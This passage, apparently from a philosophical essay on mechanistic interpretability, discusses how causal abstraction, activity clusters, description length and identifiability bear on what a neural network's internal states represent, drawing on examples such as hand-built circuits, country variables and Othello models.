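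The advantage came partly from the choice of where in the model to probe. With the Chinese names, a probe for distinguishing right from wrong answers scored 0.81 on the causal variable, 0.61 at the end of the prompt, and 0.54 on the activity left after removing the variable. On familiar prompts, many parts of the model carried information about whether it would be right. Few of these remained informative on unfamiliar prompts, and those few largely coincided with the places where interventions had the predicted effects. This is good evidence that we can learn something from a state's causal role that we can't learn from correlation.

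It is weaker evidence about misrepresentation. In its basic form, the method takes the expected answer from the model's own response to the unfamiliar prompt. Suppose the model places a Belgian city in France because its country variable has the value "France". Inserting that value into the familiar prompts will make them come out as "France" too, so the method will wrongly predict that the model was right. The method is better at detecting answers that bypass the variable. After two examples from Suriname, for instance, the model might answer "Suriname" again although its country variable correctly says "Germany". The state would then be accurate, and the fault would lie in how the model used it. (For the names, Huang and colleagues also describe a version that takes the variable's correct value from the prompt, which would detect a wrong value.)

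A state can also represent something accurately but be a poor predictor of whether the model will answer correctly. Huang and colleagues found that predictions generally improved as interchange intervention accuracy rose, but this no longer held near 100%. Some states in early layers had strong effects on the answer but predicted correctness badly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that, if two candidates for a variable have similar intervention accuracy, we might prefer the one that better predicts correctness. That makes sense for catching errors, but it isn't a fair test of content, since B2 still represents the faces even when the last gate is unreliable.

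### Clusters and new examples

The argument that generalisation justifies talk of content predates today's language models. Shea's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), sets out the reasoning in detail. *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (Shea, 2007) defends representation in artificial neural networks by proposing what the vehicles of content are.

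To answer a sceptic who thinks that networks merely memorise associations, we have to explain how a network succeeds. A list of its weights isn't an adequate explanation. Networks trained on the same task usually end up with very different weights, so the list doesn't show what their successes have in common. It also doesn't explain why a network correctly answers examples that weren't in its training data.

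Shea proposes that the vehicles of content are clusters of activity. Each input produces a point in a layer's activity space, and after training these points often form clusters. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to convert written English into speech sounds, grouped its inputs into vowels and consonants as a step towards identifying individual sounds. When a new example falls into an existing cluster, the next layer responds to it as it did to the earlier examples, because nearby points produce similar weighted sums.

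Treating a new example like the old ones gives the right answer only if it resembles them in a way that matters to the task. Shea argues that such a resemblance is unlikely to occur repeatedly by chance. To explain the network's success, we must therefore mention the property that the examples share, and in doing so we treat the cluster as representing that property. A cluster's content is the task-relevant property that its training examples share and that distinguishes them from examples in other clusters. If a new example falls into the cluster without having the property, the network misrepresents it.

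A network's failure to generalise can show that we have attributed the wrong content to its internal states. Shea cites an unpublished case in which researchers trained a network to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on the original photographs but failed badly on a new batch. The original photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon, and the network had learned to respond to the light.

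Clusters exclude the recodings in the triviality theorem, which can give neighbouring states entirely different values. But they don't pick out B2 in the hand-built network. Its first layer has nine possible states, three for the shapes combined with three for the faces, and no natural cluster contains all and only the states in which the faces match. The network treats nearby states similarly, but it can also treat distant states the same way, as it does with the face states (0, 1) and (1, 0). We could find B2 by looking for clusters in u₃ and u₄ alone and testing which differences matter, but we got the idea of looking at those two units together from the algorithm.

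### Which mappings support prediction

A rule that favours short descriptions might exclude suspicious mappings without requiring clusters. Under the principle of *minimum description length*, the best hypothesis is the one that takes the least space to write down, together with whatever it leaves unexplained. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that people and neural networks both learn in ways that fit this principle. The compact algorithms that researchers propose may therefore resemble the ones that learners find. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite evidence from small networks in which a general algorithm gradually replaced memorised solutions as the networks became able to generalise.

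If we count the length of the recoding as well as the algorithm, this rule excludes the mapping in the triviality proof, which needs either a long list or a second copy of the algorithm. But the rule barely counts against the D-circuit, whose recoding adds a single comparison. It can even favour the wrong answer when D2 is a table with sixteen rows, because a description using three gates is shorter than the table but includes comparisons that the circuit never makes. Trained networks don't always use compact methods either, as the many narrow rules in the Othello model suggest.

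Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on whether the vehicles are "native to how the system works". A new input can affect a variable in the right way only if the system's ordinary processing carries the input to that variable. This requirement excludes mappings that depend on states the network never enters by itself. It also gives a reason to start with linear mappings, although they expect researchers to need curved ones too. The requirement would be circular if "native" just meant "whatever generalises", because it then couldn't explain why something generalises.

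*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) suggests one independent measure. Sun and Toneva hold that matching a network to an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network runs it. They test whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying the algorithm. For each network, they make variants that differ only in ways that shouldn't affect its method. They then check whether the two networks' internal activity is as similar, after a linear recoding, as that of variants of the same network.

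The researchers tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers were nearly the same. But their similarity, measured from 0 to 1, was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. An unrestricted mapping would erase such differences, because it could match all the algorithms to any network that met the theorem's assumptions. The result supports linear mappings, though only for networks constrained to follow known algorithms.

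Theories of the task can also limit the search for alignment maps. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that this search is essentially unconstrained, and that linguistics can supply explicit restrictions that evidence could refute. Its case studies concern the sounds of language and the structure of words. As a simple illustration, "b" differs from "p" as "d" differs from "t", because the vocal cords vibrate for the first sound in each pair. We could require one variable to capture this difference in both pairs, which would exclude a mapping that handled each pair separately. But a network may organise its task differently from our theories. A rule that Othello networks must represent discs as black or white would have excluded the better variable, "mine or yours".

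Statisticians call a learned representation *identifiable* when the data and some stated assumptions determine it except for certain harmless differences. Zaghw and colleagues discuss methods that can recover whole blocks of coordinates, though not the order of the blocks or the coding inside each one. In a small experiment with artificial data, they trained networks independently, translated interventions on blocks from one network to another, and found that the interventions still had approximately the intended effects. The identifiability guarantee rules out mappings that mix separate blocks, but it depends on assumptions about how the data arose, such as that they are a sum of separate contributions from each block. It also covers only which factors a representation recovers, so we still need interventions to find out which of them the network uses.

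### Spurious success, narrow domains and our interests

A false mapping can pass a test on new inputs if they resemble the old ones too closely. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a program with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. Under the post's definition of causal abstraction, a simpler model that attributes the output to the wrong input still counts as valid. That model will predict correctly in any new case where the inputs are equal, and will fail only when they differ. The tank network might likewise have passed a test on photographs held back from the original batch. A useful test therefore has to separate the property we have in mind from others that usually accompany it.

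Researchers still need to limit the mapping when they predict a model's own mistakes, as Huang and colleagues did. Anyone who can solve a task can tell which of a network's answers are right. A non-linear map that compares objects itself could therefore predict which of an untrained network's answers happened to be correct, even though nothing in the network represented the comparison. Huang and colleagues used rotations, which can't compare two objects, so their predictions are better evidence about the model than such a map's would be. They did not test whether more flexible maps would predict as well.

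The opposite worry is that a real representation may have a narrow use. The frog's cell doesn't help with arrows, but that is no reason to deny that it represents flies. The criterion should require success with new examples inside the state's domain, such as flies the frog has never seen. Memorised facts seem harder to fit into this criterion, since knowing the capital of France doesn't help anyone work out the capital of Peru, but they can still be useful in new contexts. Huang and colleagues treat naming a city's country as looking up stored pairs, and the country variable remained informative when the template changed to another language.

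But if we could narrow the domain after every failure, no claim would ever fail. A reader of the puzzle about equal inputs suggested adding the condition that the inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct without making the explanation good, since the explanation would still credit the wrong input. That seems right. A child who fails with arrows may still represent whether faces match, but we should accept that narrower claim only if further tests with faces, or interventions on B2, support it.

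A more philosophical objection is that usefulness depends on what we want to predict, whereas what a state represents should not. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that good explanations suit the goals of the people who use them, and that representational claims are closely connected to those goals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) similarly rejects the assumption that every network has one correct division into parts. Some popular tools divide a network's activity into finer or coarser features depending on the researcher's settings. Williams and colleagues would judge such divisions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

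Much of this dependence on interests is harmless. Someone who wants to predict the hand-built network's answers needs to know only whether the faces match, while someone else may care which face is smiling. The network's first layer has a state for each, and our interests determine which one we ask about, but not whether correcting one answer will also correct the other three. Prediction can therefore be evidence about a state's causal role without being part of what gives the state its content. That role already includes how the state would respond to new inputs.

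But if causal role alone fixes content, the triviality theorem is still a problem. Its recoding can cover every possible input from the start, so testing it on new inputs can't rule it out. We could exclude it by requiring that a mapping fitted to some of the inputs also work for the rest. Whether a given kind of mapping passes depends on the network, not on our interests. But we still have to decide which kinds to allow, because flexible mappings passed this test even in untrained networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one set of tasks to another, but they don't say what would determine it in a particular case.
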